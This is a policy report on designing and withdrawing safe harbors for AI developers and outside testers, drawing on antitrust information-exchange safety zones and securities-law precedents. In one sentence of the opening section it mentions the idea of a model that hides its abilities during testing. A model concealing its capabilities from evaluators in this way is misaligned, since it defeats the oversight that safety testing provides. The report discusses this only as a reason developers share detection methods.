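# Designing and retiring safe harbors in AI safety regulation

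## What a safe harbor is and how it changes behavior

A safe harbor is a legal promise to reduce or remove liability for people or firms that meet qualifying conditions. These conditions are stated in advance and set out what the person or firm must do or avoid doing. More than a million US employers a year use E-Verify, a federal service that works this way. An employer checks a new hire against a government database and faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to have had no right to work (University of Texas School of Law, *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All*, 2025).

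"Safe harbor" is an old nautical term. Ross Davies, in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (2020), dates its metaphorical use in American law to the 1950s and notes that Congress almost never puts the label on a statute. He guesses that legislators write in broad terms and leave courts and agencies to define which conduct is protected. If he is right, judges and officials shaped many safe harbors and can also change them.

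From 2024 to 2026, lawmakers and researchers proposed safe harbors for companies that develop AI and for outsiders who test their models. They worried that the people who know most about a dangerous model might keep quiet because speaking would expose them to lawsuits or penalties. The proposals concern three activities, each with a different legal risk.

### Sharing evaluations, reporting incidents, testing models

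Evaluation sharing means that developers exchange tests, results and methods concerning dangerous model behavior with each other or with government. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most to exchange; laws usually define them by computing power or cost. If one of them works out how to detect a model that hides its abilities during a test, the others would benefit from having the method. But these companies are also rivals. Peter Carstensen and Annkathrin Marschall, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2024, argued that the law should presume that information exchanges among rivals are illegal, because sharing confidential, competitively sensitive information usually restrains competition. A conversation about test results can drift to launch dates or prices, which are long-standing antitrust concerns.

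Incident reporting means telling a government body or the public that a model caused harm or came close to it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national governance, scores an official reporting channel, a statutory duty to report and the coverage of near misses separately, since a country may have one without the others. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes one database that gathers publicly reported harms and another that takes submissions from users, and calls such efforts fragmented. Neither method reliably captures what a developer knows from its own logs. A developer that volunteers this information may give a regulator, an injured user or its own shareholders evidence to use against it. Employees who report also take a risk. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing whistleblower protections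 tend to cover them only if they speak on an appropriate topic and follow the established reporting procedure.

Outside researchers also test models, often by red teaming, which means trying to make a model fail or cause harm. Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, within stated limits on harm, privacy and disclosure. It can still breach a developer's terms of service. HackerOne, which runs programs that let companies receive reports of security flaws, says in its *Safe Harbor* statement that many anti-hacking laws are so outdated and broad that even ethical researchers could face liability. Because the researcher did not build the flawed product, a law can protect the researcher without changing the developer's liability. This is much harder to do when the developer reports the flaw.

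### Legal forms and whom they bind

Lawmakers can write the promise in several forms. The practical differences are when the protection takes effect, who has to prove what, and who can still sue or prosecute.

| Form | What the protected party gains | Whom it binds | Who usually remains free to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The case stops at the outset | Whoever the statute covers, which may include private plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors | Anyone the statute exempts, often criminal prosecutors |
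| Affirmative defense | A way to defeat the claim after raising the defense and proving it | Parties bringing the kinds of claim that the statute lists, often private plaintiffs | Regulators and plaintiffs with other kinds of claim |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes compliance until the other side proves otherwise | The plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor who brings the covered claim | The same party, once it has enough contrary proof |
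| Limit on the use of disclosed information | The report cannot serve as evidence, or only for stated purposes | The agencies, prosecutors or litigants that the statute names | Anyone who obtains the facts from another source |
| Agency's promise not to enforce | Relief from action by that agency | The agency, for as long as it keeps the policy | Other agencies, prosecutors and private plaintiffs |
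| Company's promise about its own terms | No lawsuit or other legal action by that company | The company | Prosecutors, regulators and third parties |

Immunity is the most valuable protection for a defendant because it saves the cost of litigation as well as the judgment. Section 230, the US provision that protects online services from liability for what their users post, usually ends a case on a motion to dismiss, though it does not cover federal crimes. In *Designing Optimal Safe Harbors & Immunities*, Goldman notes that Section 230's key passage has 26 words and no formal prerequisites, and he recommends brevity and minimal prerequisites for safe harbors generally. This advice is sound if the aim is to give defendants certainty. It fits less well where the public wants something in return, such as a test result or a prompt report, because a safe harbor without qualifying conditions does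 not require defendants to provide it.

An affirmative defense comes into play later and is more burdensome to use. According to USLegal's *Civil Procedure Affirmative Defenses Law and Legal Definition*, a defendant in a civil case must raise it in the formal answer to the complaint or lose it, and must then prove it. Under New York criminal law, as given in FindLaw's *Penal Law*, prosecutors must disprove an ordinary defense beyond a reasonable doubt, but the accused must prove an affirmative defense by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. A researcher with a valid affirmative defense may still spend a year in court proving it.

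A presumption moves that burden to the other side, and its strength depends on what evidence can rebut it. Under the SAFETY Act, a US law for sellers of anti-terrorism technology, a seller seeking certification must show the Department of Homeland Security that its product performs as intended and is safe for that use. Once the product is certified, the seller can claim a defense that limits all liability. Opponents can overcome this defense only with evidence of fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's submission to the department, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Finding a Cyber Safe Harbor in the SAFETY Act* (2015) explains. Poor performance years later is therefore not enough by itself to overcome the defense.

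Some laws keep companies liable but reduce how much they are likely to pay. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) finds that some state safe harbors for companies that adopt a cybersecurity framework provide an affirmative defense, while others restrict class actions or limit damages.

Promises from a single agency or company are the weakest because they bind only whoever makes them. The US antitrust agencies described "safety zones" for conduct they would not normally challenge, but private plaintiffs could still sue over it. HackerOne recommends that companies declare good-faith research authorized and promise not to take legal action over it. A prosecutor need not honor that promise, although the authorization may help the researcher argue that no unauthorized access took place. Protection also depends on which legislature grants it, since Congress can displace state claims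 but a state legislature cannot bar federal enforcement.

### Why lawmakers add a rule to a vague standard

Most safe harbors accompany a standard such as "reasonable care". A court or agency decides what a standard requires after people have acted, whereas a rule specifies this in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more afterwards, because each person must work out what they require and each adjudicator must do so again. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out what it requires at little expense. But a rule fits less well than a standard, because a rule written in advance will catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct.

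A safe harbor lets lawmakers write a rule for only the part of the field they understand. Nobody can list today every precaution a frontier developer will have to take in three years to meet a standard of reasonable care. But a legislature might be confident that certain testing, done now, is enough to meet that standard. It can write a rule saying so and leave everything else to be judged under the standard.

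Firms have their own reasons to want the legal certainty a safe harbor provides. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, consider a firm that has already chosen its best level of compliance when the law becomes less certain. Adjusting its effort slightly gains the firm almost nothing, because it was already near the best level, while the added chance that a regulator will disapprove is a direct loss. They conclude that it is unsurprising when large, well-advised companies lobby for clarity and accept less favorable rules to get it. Regulators can use this in bargaining, since a developer that badly wants certainty should be willing to meet demanding conditions to qualify for a safe harbor. A proposal that offers certainty on easy conditions therefore deserves some suspicion.

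A safe harbor does not change the legal status of conduct outside it. An employee whom E-Verify does not confirm, for example, may still prove eligibility with a green card. But a safe harbor can change behavior a great deal in practice. In *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), the legal scholar Susan Morse compares it with its opposite, the sure shipwreck, a rule that marks some conduct as certainly unlawful and leaves the rest to the standard. The scholarly note *Convergence versus Bunching* (2015) reports her claim that the two create different incentives. If a government announces that it will not question a lobbyist who spends up to $10 on food and drink for an official, Morse expects lobbyists to spend exactly $10, including those who would otherwise have spent less or more. A rule that condemned spending above $50 would not reassure a lobbyist who spent $40, and a cautious lobbyist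 would stay well below the limit.

An AI safe harbor can lead some developers to test more and others to test less. If qualifying requires one test, careless developers will run it, but a developer that would have run six tests has a reason to stop at one.

*The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) argues that people outside a safe harbor may find their conduct treated as illegal even though no law prohibits it. Morse finds this most likely when an intermediary applies the safe harbor to someone else, because checking individual cases costs money and carries risk. Some employers, for example, reject any applicant whom E-Verify does not confirm, including people whose names are misspelled in the database. In 2004, the Texas state education agency told school districts that their special education designations would raise no audit flag if those students made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment.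 Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency had not forbidden districts to exceed 8.5%, but administrators wanted to avoid audits. An insurer or cloud provider could treat an AI safe harbor the same way and refuse business from a small developer that used a different but adequate testing method.

### What a shield does to the decision to report

A hypothetical example shows how a safe harbor can change a firm's decision, and what drawbacks it can have. A firm discovers that its model has caused a harmful incident, and an enforcement action would cost it $50 million. If the firm stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the regulator discovers the incident, in which case enforcement is certain, so the expected cost is $5 million. If the firm reports the incident, there is a 40% chance of enforcement, so the expected cost is $20 million. A firm that considers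 only these expected costs will therefore stay silent.

If a shield cuts the chance of enforcement after a report to 5%, reporting costs the firm $2.5 million, half the cost of silence, so the firm reports. Without a shield, the firm would also report if better inspection raised the chance of discovery to 50%, because silence would then cost $25 million and reporting $20 million.

A larger penalty does not have this effect. Doubling it to $100 million raises the expected cost of silence to $10 million and of reporting to $40 million, which widens the gap. Because the penalty is the same either way, only the probability of incurring it determines which choice is cheaper. A heavier penalty for concealment alone could work, but with a 10% chance of discovery and the ordinary penalty still at $50 million, it would have to exceed $200 million to make silence more expensive than reporting.

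The example also shows why it matters whom a shield binds. If the shield binds only the regulator, and a private lawsuit will cost the firm $4 million whenever the incident becomes known, then staying silent has an expected cost of $5.4 million (10% of $54 million). Reporting costs $6.5 million, because the lawsuit follows every report. The firm therefore goes back to staying silent, even though the regulator has kept its promise.

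The example so far begins after the incident. Now suppose it is the day before, and the firm can spend $3 million on a measure that is certain to prevent the incident, which will otherwise certainly occur. Leaving the lawsuit aside, an incident costs the firm $5 million without a shield, so it pays for prevention. With the 5% shield, an incident costs $2.5 million, which is less than prevention, so the firm lets it happen and files a report. The regulator receives the report, but its shield encouraged the harm.

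That shield covered the reported harm. A narrower shield would cover only the act of reporting. The regulator could not use the report against the firm, but could still punish the incident using evidence it found elsewhere. If a firm that reports faces the same 10% chance of punishment as one that stays silent, either choice costs it $5 million, and it still has reason to spend $3 million on prevention.

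| Arrangement in the invented example | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | The firm's choice | Most it would pay to prevent the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, 10% chance of discovery | $5 million | $20 million | Silence | $5 million |
| Shield for the harm: 5% chance of enforcement | $5 million | $2.5 million | Report | $2.5 million |
| Shield for the act of reporting only | $5 million | $5 million | Indifferent | $5 million |
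| No shield, 50% chance of discovery | $25 million | $20 million | Report | $20 million |

In the third row, where the firm is indifferent between reporting and staying silent, a small penalty for failing to report would be enough to favor reporting. A penalty with an expected cost of $1 million would raise the expected cost of silence to $6 million without weakening the incentive to prevent harm. Keeping the chance of punishment at 10% is harder. Investigators can follow leads from a report, so unless the limit on use covers those leads as well as the report itself, the chance of punishment will rise back toward 40%.

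Formal models support the concern about shielding harm, but they also show that leniency can sometimes strengthen deterrence. Beard, Ford and Stern (2018), in *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets*, modeled the protection of online platforms from copyright claims and found that near-zero liability promotes platforms that infringe. In Angelucci and Han's model of corporate crime, an authority that offers employees a lower sanction for confessing can raise deterrence without more audits, even though the lower sanction makes the offense itself more tempting. Full amnesty is best in their model when the employees are risk-neutral. For employers, only a partial reduction is best, and an AI developer reporting its own incident looks more like the employer.

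Some proposals let a safe harbor protect firms from liability for the harm itself and try to limit the drawbacks by setting conditions for qualifying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessment of leading AI companies, models its approach on regimes in which a firm can receive reduced penalties or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. These regimes exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases.

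Evidence from environmental law gives some reason to think such bargains can work. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance, and that regulators moved enforcement resources away from them. But the pair's earlier study of a US Environmental Protection Agency program, reported by Government Executive in *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found the improvement only at facilities with clean records. Short's later work, as described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, suggests that surveillance by regulators does more than threats to make firms keep their promises. That is a reason for caution about rewarding disclosure with less scrutiny. In the invented example, a regulator that stopped inspecting firms after their first report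 would push the chance of discovery back toward 10%, and it might never learn of the second incident.

### Gaming, staleness and withdrawal

Gaming means meeting the letter of a qualifying condition while defeating its purpose. In the 1990s the US Department of Education offered to treat a college's sports program as nondiscriminatory if the proportions of women and men among its athletes were close to those in the student body. Some colleges met the target by shrinking men's teams, usually in low-revenue sports such as wrestling and gymnastics, according to the University of Texas School of Law. This raised women's share of athletes without adding places for them. A developer could similarly run a required test on a version of its model that it never intends to release.

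A safe harbor condition is stale when it no longer tracks the risk it was written for. Staleness arises because a rule's content is set before anyone acts, which is also what makes rules attractive in Kaplow's account. A court applying a standard of reasonable care can ask what a careful developer would have done last month, but a condition that names a particular test goes on protecting developers after their models have outgrown that test, even if everyone acts in good faith.

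Withdrawal means ending a safe harbor through expiry, repeal, agency decision or court ruling. Safe harbors often expire through a sunset, a date on which the protection ends unless lawmakers renew it. The Texas education agency rescinded its 8.5% policy in 2017, after a federal letter of reprimand. Davies describes an older case from American labor law. From 1951, an employer could refuse to bargain with a union if it doubted in good faith that most of its workers still supported the union. In 2001 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency in charge, abandoned that test and let employers withdraw recognition on their own only if the union had actually lost its majority.

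Protection can also shrink while its text stays the same. Davies traces a 1959 exemption that let garment workers' unions pressure companies beyond their own employers. Courts at first enforced it almost absolutely, but later began to weigh ambiguous contract clauses on the evidence. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the exemption did not protect a union from claims that it had failed to represent its own members fairly. The union still won that case, but it could no longer assume that the exemption would end such a claim.

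Withdrawing a safe harbor raises the problem of reliance, because people who acted on the protection may then be exposed to liability. An employer can stop using a test as soon as it loses protection, but a developer cannot take back incident reports it has already sent to a regulator under a safe harbor.

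## Antitrust safety zones for information exchange, 1993–2023

In 1993, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) created a safe harbor for health care competitors that wanted to compare prices and wages. Firms in other industries copied its conditions, and both agencies withdrew it in 2023. The safe harbor is relevant to evaluation sharing because it was meant to separate useful exchanges among rivals from collusive ones with a short list of conditions, most of which anyone could check.

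### How one survey can help buyers or sellers

A hospital that sets nurses' pay wants to know roughly what other hospitals pay, and nurses may gain when it finds out that it pays too little. An insurer can bargain better if it knows the going price of an operation. But the same figures are also useful to sellers who want to avoid competing. Suppose three firms have an understanding not to undercut one another. Any of them can still win a customer with a secret discount, so the arrangement survives only if the other two find out soon enough to respond. The economist George Stigler described this problem in 1964, and a survey that exposes discounts solves it for the sellers.

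Economists have not settled which effect is usually stronger. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) describes conflicting views in the literature, including the view that better information helps firms plan and that buyers share the gain.

American courts treat an agreement on prices as illegal per se, without an elaborate inquiry into its effects. They judge an exchange of information that is not part of such an agreement under the "rule of reason", weighing the likely harm against the benefits. In a Miami speech published as *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division*, Mekki (2023) took two questions from the Supreme Court's *Gypsum* decision: how the industry is structured and what kind of information the firms exchange. Exchanges of current prices carry the most risk, and courts prefer industry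 averages to figures that identify a seller or a sale. Coordination is easier among few sellers, but courts have also sustained claims over exchanges among 18 container makers and among 365 hardwood firms.

### What publication did to Danish concrete prices

Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, believed that buyers would shop around if they could see what each seller actually charged. Makers of ready-mixed concrete posted rigid list prices but gave individual customers confidential discounts, which averaged 25% to 31%. In October 1993 the council decided to collect invoice prices for two standard grades from 18 production sites in three regions, and to publish them firm by firm about once a quarter. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) studied the next seven quarters of data in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*.

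The average price of the two grades rose 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose 1.9%. The change was sharpest around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, where the sampled plants held nearly the whole market. The council released the January prices on April 8 and the April prices on July 5. Between April and July, prices at four plants in the area rose by 20% to 25%, and then stayed near that level. Prices at these plants had varied by up to 30% around their mean early on, but by the end they varied by 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

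A construction boom probably doesn't explain the price increases. The Danish building industry was recovering from a recession, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Even in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, producers used only about 41% of their production capacity and 62% of their distribution capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved in 1994, and cement got cheaper. Albaek and colleagues concluded that publication had let the firms compete less hard. They had no comparison regions, and the council refused them its earlier data, so they could not rule out the effects of other changes that year, but the timing and the convergence of prices are hard to explain otherwise. The council stopped publishing in December 1996, after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

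The Danish scheme had some of the safeguards that American lawyers came to trust. A government body ran the survey, the figures were about three months old when published, and buyers could read them too. But the figures identified each firm, so every firm could look up its rivals.

### The safety zone and its conditions

In their health-care statements of the 1990s, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge certain written surveys "absent extraordinary circumstances". The promise covered surveys of prices for health services and of pay for health workers. To qualify, a survey had to meet all of these conditions:

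- A third party managed it, such as a consultant, a university, a trade association or a government agency.
- The contributors' data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25% of any statistic, after weighting.
- The results were aggregated enough that no recipient could work out what a particular provider charged or paid.

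The agencies gave one purpose for all the conditions: to stop providers from using an exchange to discuss or coordinate their prices or costs. The role of each condition can be inferred from that purpose. Using a third party keeps rivals from meeting to share data, where a conversation about last year's prices might turn to next year's. The age limit prevents a firm from using the survey to detect a rival's discount in time to match it.

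The two numerical limits make it hard to work out an individual hospital's prices from a survey. In a hypothetical survey of two hospitals with an average price of $900, the hospital that charges $1,000 can calculate that the other charges $800. With five equally weighted hospitals, it can learn only the average of the other four. The 25% cap is for surveys in which one large hospital would otherwise supply most of the data, making the average close to that hospital's own price.

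The final condition, on aggregation, has to cover disclosures that the numerical conditions miss. Suppose five hospitals report an average price of $1,000. A sixth joins the next survey and the average rises to $1,050. If the first five have not changed their prices, the sixth must charge $1,300. Both surveys satisfy the rules on numbers and shares, but anyone with both reports can work out the sixth hospital's price. The aggregation condition is a standard rather than a rule, in the sense used earlier, because somebody has to judge what a recipient could infer. A lawyer can check the other conditions against a spreadsheet, which probably made them easier to copy.

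A survey outside the safety zone was not automatically illegal. The agencies said they would generally weigh its anticompetitive effect against its justification, and would very likely regard exchanges of future prices as anticompetitive. Providers who were unsure could ask for an opinion, which the agencies promised to give within 90 days of receiving the necessary information.

### A template for other industries

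The agencies had written these conditions for hospitals and doctors, but lawyers in other industries had little else as specific to rely on. The statements served as guidance in many industries, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023), a law firm's note to clients. Mekki complained that firms had misread the safety zones and applied them to industries the agencies never had in mind. A survey organizer in the meat industry, for example, who met every condition could reasonably argue that the safety zone applied, but the agencies had not promised that it did.

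Agri Stats, an Indiana data company, shows how a third party can make an information exchange more effective. It drew figures on prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems, standardized them and returned them to the processors in reports and meetings. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information*, Agri Stats and the processors historically refused to give the same information to restaurants, grocers and other meat buyers. The department and six states sued the company in late 2023. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) recounts their allegations that Agri Stats collected some data as often as weekly, anonymized them only loosely and encouraged processors to raise prices and cut output. Agri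 Stats answered that the government had no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases or output cuts, and compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking, which can make firms more efficient. The judge let the case go forward, and the parties settled in May 2026, shortly before trial.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage fed competing landlords' private data into those recommendations and so helped them keep rents up. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) reported that RealPage's lawyer called the data "aggregated and anonymized" and said they had led to lower rents. That defense uses the language of the safety zone, whose aggregation condition concerned what recipients could identify. The condition leaves a gap in the template,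 because a landlord who receives only a recommended rent may never see a rival's figures even though the software used them.

Neither case is a clear example of gaming, because both companies could claim to meet some conditions but not others. The Justice Department described Agri Stats reports that broke figures down by company or facility, which would fail the aggregation condition. If RealPage's daily recommendations drew on rivals' recent rents, as the department alleged, they would probably have failed the age limit. Mekki went further in her speech and said that harmful conduct could satisfy "many if not all" of the factors. Her examples show only that meeting individual conditions is not enough. In one, at least 15 poultry processors allegedly exchanged wage data through a data consultant, which shows that neither an intermediary nor a large number of contributors is sufficient. She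 gave no example of an exchange that met every condition and still did harm.

Contributors can also distort the statistic. In July 2026 three egg producers settled state and federal claims that they had colluded to manipulate a price benchmark, according to Law360's *Egg Producers Settle Collusion Claims From DOJ, States*. The safety zone's conditions did not require anyone to check that contributors reported honestly.

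The two settlements are the best evidence of what enforcers now want from an information exchange. Techyes' *Doj realpage settlement rent setting software* reports the RealPage settlement's limit on the age of data, and REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* reports its geographic limit.

| Subject | Health-care safety zone | Agri Stats settlement (proposed) | RealPage settlement |
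|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | Required | Allowed, under a monitor | Allowed, under a monitor |
| Age of data | More than 3 months | At least 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions | At least 12 months for landlords' data that power the algorithm |
| Detail | No provider identifiable; at least five contributors, none above 25% | No company named or ranked; many industry figures no finer than quartiles | No models of geographic effects narrower than a state |
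| Prices | Allowed if old and aggregated | No sales reports or nonpublic prices | No use of rivals' nonpublic prices when recommending a rent |

Much of the data Agri Stats may still report can be less than three months old, the minimum age under the old safety zone, while RealPage's data must be far older. A fixed three-month minimum was evidently wrong for both, because how long a figure stays useful depends on what the recipient can do with it.

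The Agri Stats settlement also requires the company to offer its reports to meat buyers on similar terms, which the safety zone never required. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that enforcers now care whether both sides of a market can see the data. The Danish experience suggests that this term alone may not help much, since concrete buyers could see every price and still paid more. The settlement's limits on detail probably matter more. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that wanted Agri Stats shut down, called the deal "a slap on the wrist" in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026).

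The Agri Stats settlement needs a judge's approval, and none had been reported by early December 2026. A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in 2026, according to the North Carolina station WSOC-TV, and RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The company still faced claims from a group of states, which asked the court in September to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had ended those claims too, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

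The agencies' promise did not bind private plaintiffs, some of whom sued while the safety zones were still in force. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported that a court had approved the resulting settlements. Chicken consumers asked for final approval of their own settlement with Agri Stats in August 2026. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reported that they had been in litigation for ten years, so their case began around 2016.

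### Three withdrawals in two years

Mekki announced the first withdrawal in her speech of February 2, 2023, and the Justice Department carried it out the next day. It covered the health-care statements of 1993 and 1996 and a 2011 statement on groups of providers that share in Medicare savings. She said the agencies had drafted the safety zones when firms shared information in manila envelopes and by fax, and she questioned each of the conditions. She said that intermediaries can make an exchange more harmful, and that machine learning and pricing algorithms can extract value from data more than three months old. Having five contributors does not guarantee that an exchange is safe, she said, especially if together they hold much of the market.

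This explanation, that the safety zones became outdated, is only partly convincing for the age limit. Danish concrete makers seem to have coordinated in 1994 using data about three months old, without an algorithm. New technology made old data more revealing, but the three-month limit was already a weak safeguard wherever firms could identify each other.

In *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements*, officials called the guidance "overly permissive" on information sharing. They said they would proceed case by case, pointed firms to recent enforcement actions, and noted that such guidance creates no legal rights. Mekki said the department had no immediate plans to replace the guidance.

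The two agencies had different policies for five months, until the FTC withdrew the 1996 and 2011 statements on July 14, 2023. Its reasons were much the same as the Justice Department's. Health IT Answers' *Federal Trade Commission Withdraws Health Care Enforcement Policy Statements* reported that the FTC considered the statements largely outdated and thought they no longer reflected how health-care markets worked.

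In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. Those guidelines covered joint ventures and research agreements as well as information exchange, and had their own safety zones. The agencies said the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC vote was 3–2. The dissenters, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected that the majority was withdrawing the guidelines weeks before a change of administration and without replacing them.

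Critics outside the agencies also objected to the lack of a replacement. The American Hospital Association had asked for modernized guidelines, as the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin noted. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argued in *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* that enforcement actions were not enough to guide health-care firms. This seems right for complaints, from which firms can learn which combination of facts the government disliked, but not which of those facts it would have tolerated alone. The Agri Stats settlement is more informative because it lists what may continue, but it came more than three years after the first withdrawal and applies to one company.

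ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also disputed the premise in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). It regards information sharing between competitors as overwhelmingly good for competition and called the old safe harbor sensible. On that view, the agencies gave up a rule that mostly protected harmless conduct to reach a few bad cases. They could instead have kept the safety zone and repaired it, for example by excluding data that feed a pricing algorithm. Mekki's speech does not explain why they withdrew everything.

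### No replacement, and little evidence of what firms did

The agencies began work on new guidance in February 2026, when they opened a joint public inquiry. The FTC asked which technologies and business models needed attention and gave algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. Comments were due by April 24, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked the agencies to restore the 2000 guidelines' safe harbor for collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of the market, and to add one at 25% for research and development. A market-share test would address one of Mekki's objections because it measures how much of the market the participants control, not only how many there are.

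In July the agencies were still revising their guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and by early December they had announced no new ones. In November the Chamber asked a panel of antitrust experts about safety cooperation among AI companies. Most of those quoted in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. But because agencies could withdraw guidance so easily, firms had none after 2024.

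Claims about the effect on firms are mostly predictions. The law firm Steptoe warned after the first withdrawal that it could affect information sharing and benchmarking in every industry. After the RealPage settlement, the law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as before. These are opinions from lawyers advising clients about different events, not measurements. Testing them would require counting surveys before and after February 2023 and recording which organizers stopped, changed their methods or continued. No such count seems to have been published.

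Some evidence comes from a single firm, Agri Stats. In May 2026, more than three years after withdrawing its promise, the Justice Department described the company as still operating in the chicken market but no longer in pork or turkey. The department did not say when or why the company left those two markets. The withdrawal did not end the information exchange in chicken, and the changes now under way come from lawsuits.

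## Securities law: company forecasts and pre-arranged trading plans

There are almost no measurements of what firms did after the antitrust safety zones were withdrawn. There is better evidence from American securities law, which has one safe harbor for companies that publish forecasts and another for executives who sell shares under a pre-arranged plan. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, tightened the second in December 2022, and researchers have compared individual share sales before and after the change.

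The two safe harbors also have different kinds of conditions. A company can protect a forecast by attaching suitable warnings to it. An executive must now wait a fixed time after making a trading plan before selling.

### Forecasts and the warnings attached to them

Investors who lose money when a share price falls often sue the company for misleading them, and a forecast that failed to come true is useful evidence. A company can avoid this risk by publishing no forecasts, but then investors know less. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which protects "forward-looking statements" such as projections of revenue, profits or losses. Under the U.S. Code, a company is not liable for such a statement if any one of these is true:

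- The company identifies the statement as forward-looking and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the results materially different.
- The statement is immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to a reasonable investor.
- The plaintiff fails to prove that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

Because these routes are alternatives, a company with adequate warnings may be protected even if its chief executive knew the forecast was false. The law firm Cooley's *Important 9th Circuit Private Securities Litigation Reform Act Case Decided Today* describes a ruling to that effect, in which the court joined other federal appeals courts. A company with poor warnings may still win if the plaintiffs can't prove that its executives knew the forecast was false. The protection applies only to private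 lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case.

Two appeals court rulings show how hard it is to judge a warning. Baxter International, a maker of medical products, predicted in November 2001 that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" during 2002. It repeated the forecast until July 18, 2002, when disappointing results sent its shares from $43 to $32. Baxter's annual report had warned about interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity and product development, among many other risks, and a trial judge dismissed the investors' lawsuit because of those warnings. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote the appeals court's opinion reversing the dismissal.

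Easterbrook (2004), in *Brian Asher, et al. v. Baxter International Incorporated*, complained that the requirement of a meaningful warning "is not itself meaningful". A company needs the safe harbor only if its disclosures were false or incomplete, and an investor can then argue that the warning was inadequate too, because a complete warning would have cured the problem. Easterbrook rejected that argument as a general rule because it would leave the safe harbor with nothing to protect. He also rejected Baxter's view that naming the parts of its business was enough, because any company could then list its products, say that any of them might have problems, and stay silent about a disaster it could already see coming.

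The court sent the case back because Baxter's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. According to the complaint, Baxter closed the plants that had been its main source of low-cost dialysis products, and a sterility failure then cost it more than $10 million. The warnings may have left out the main risks, but the judges could not tell without evidence from Baxter's own files. This result is awkward because Congress meant the protection to work at the start of a case, yet a company may have to open its files to show that it qualifies.

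Easterbrook considered two stricter conditions that the statute did not require. Baxter could have published the assumptions behind its forecast, but its rivals would have used them. Baxter could also have given a range, such as growth between 8% and 18%, with the odds of falling outside it. A court could check a range more easily than a list of risks, although some risks, such as a change in Medicare coverage, are hard to express as probabilities.

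In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the court found the company's warning to investors inadequate but still ruled in the company's favor. American Express had lost $182 million on high-yield bonds in the first quarter of 2001. In a filing on May 15, it told investors to expect "substantially lower" losses over the rest of the year. Earlier that month, executives had learned that the portfolio was getting worse, and one of them told the chief executive that they did not know enough to give even a range of losses. In July the company announced a charge of $826 million.

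The filing had warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, this was close to a statement that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. The company had used the same language since at least January. The court called the warning vague and held that it did not protect the forecast. It still dismissed the case because the investors had not alleged facts that strongly suggested the executives knew the forecast was false, though the judges found that question close.

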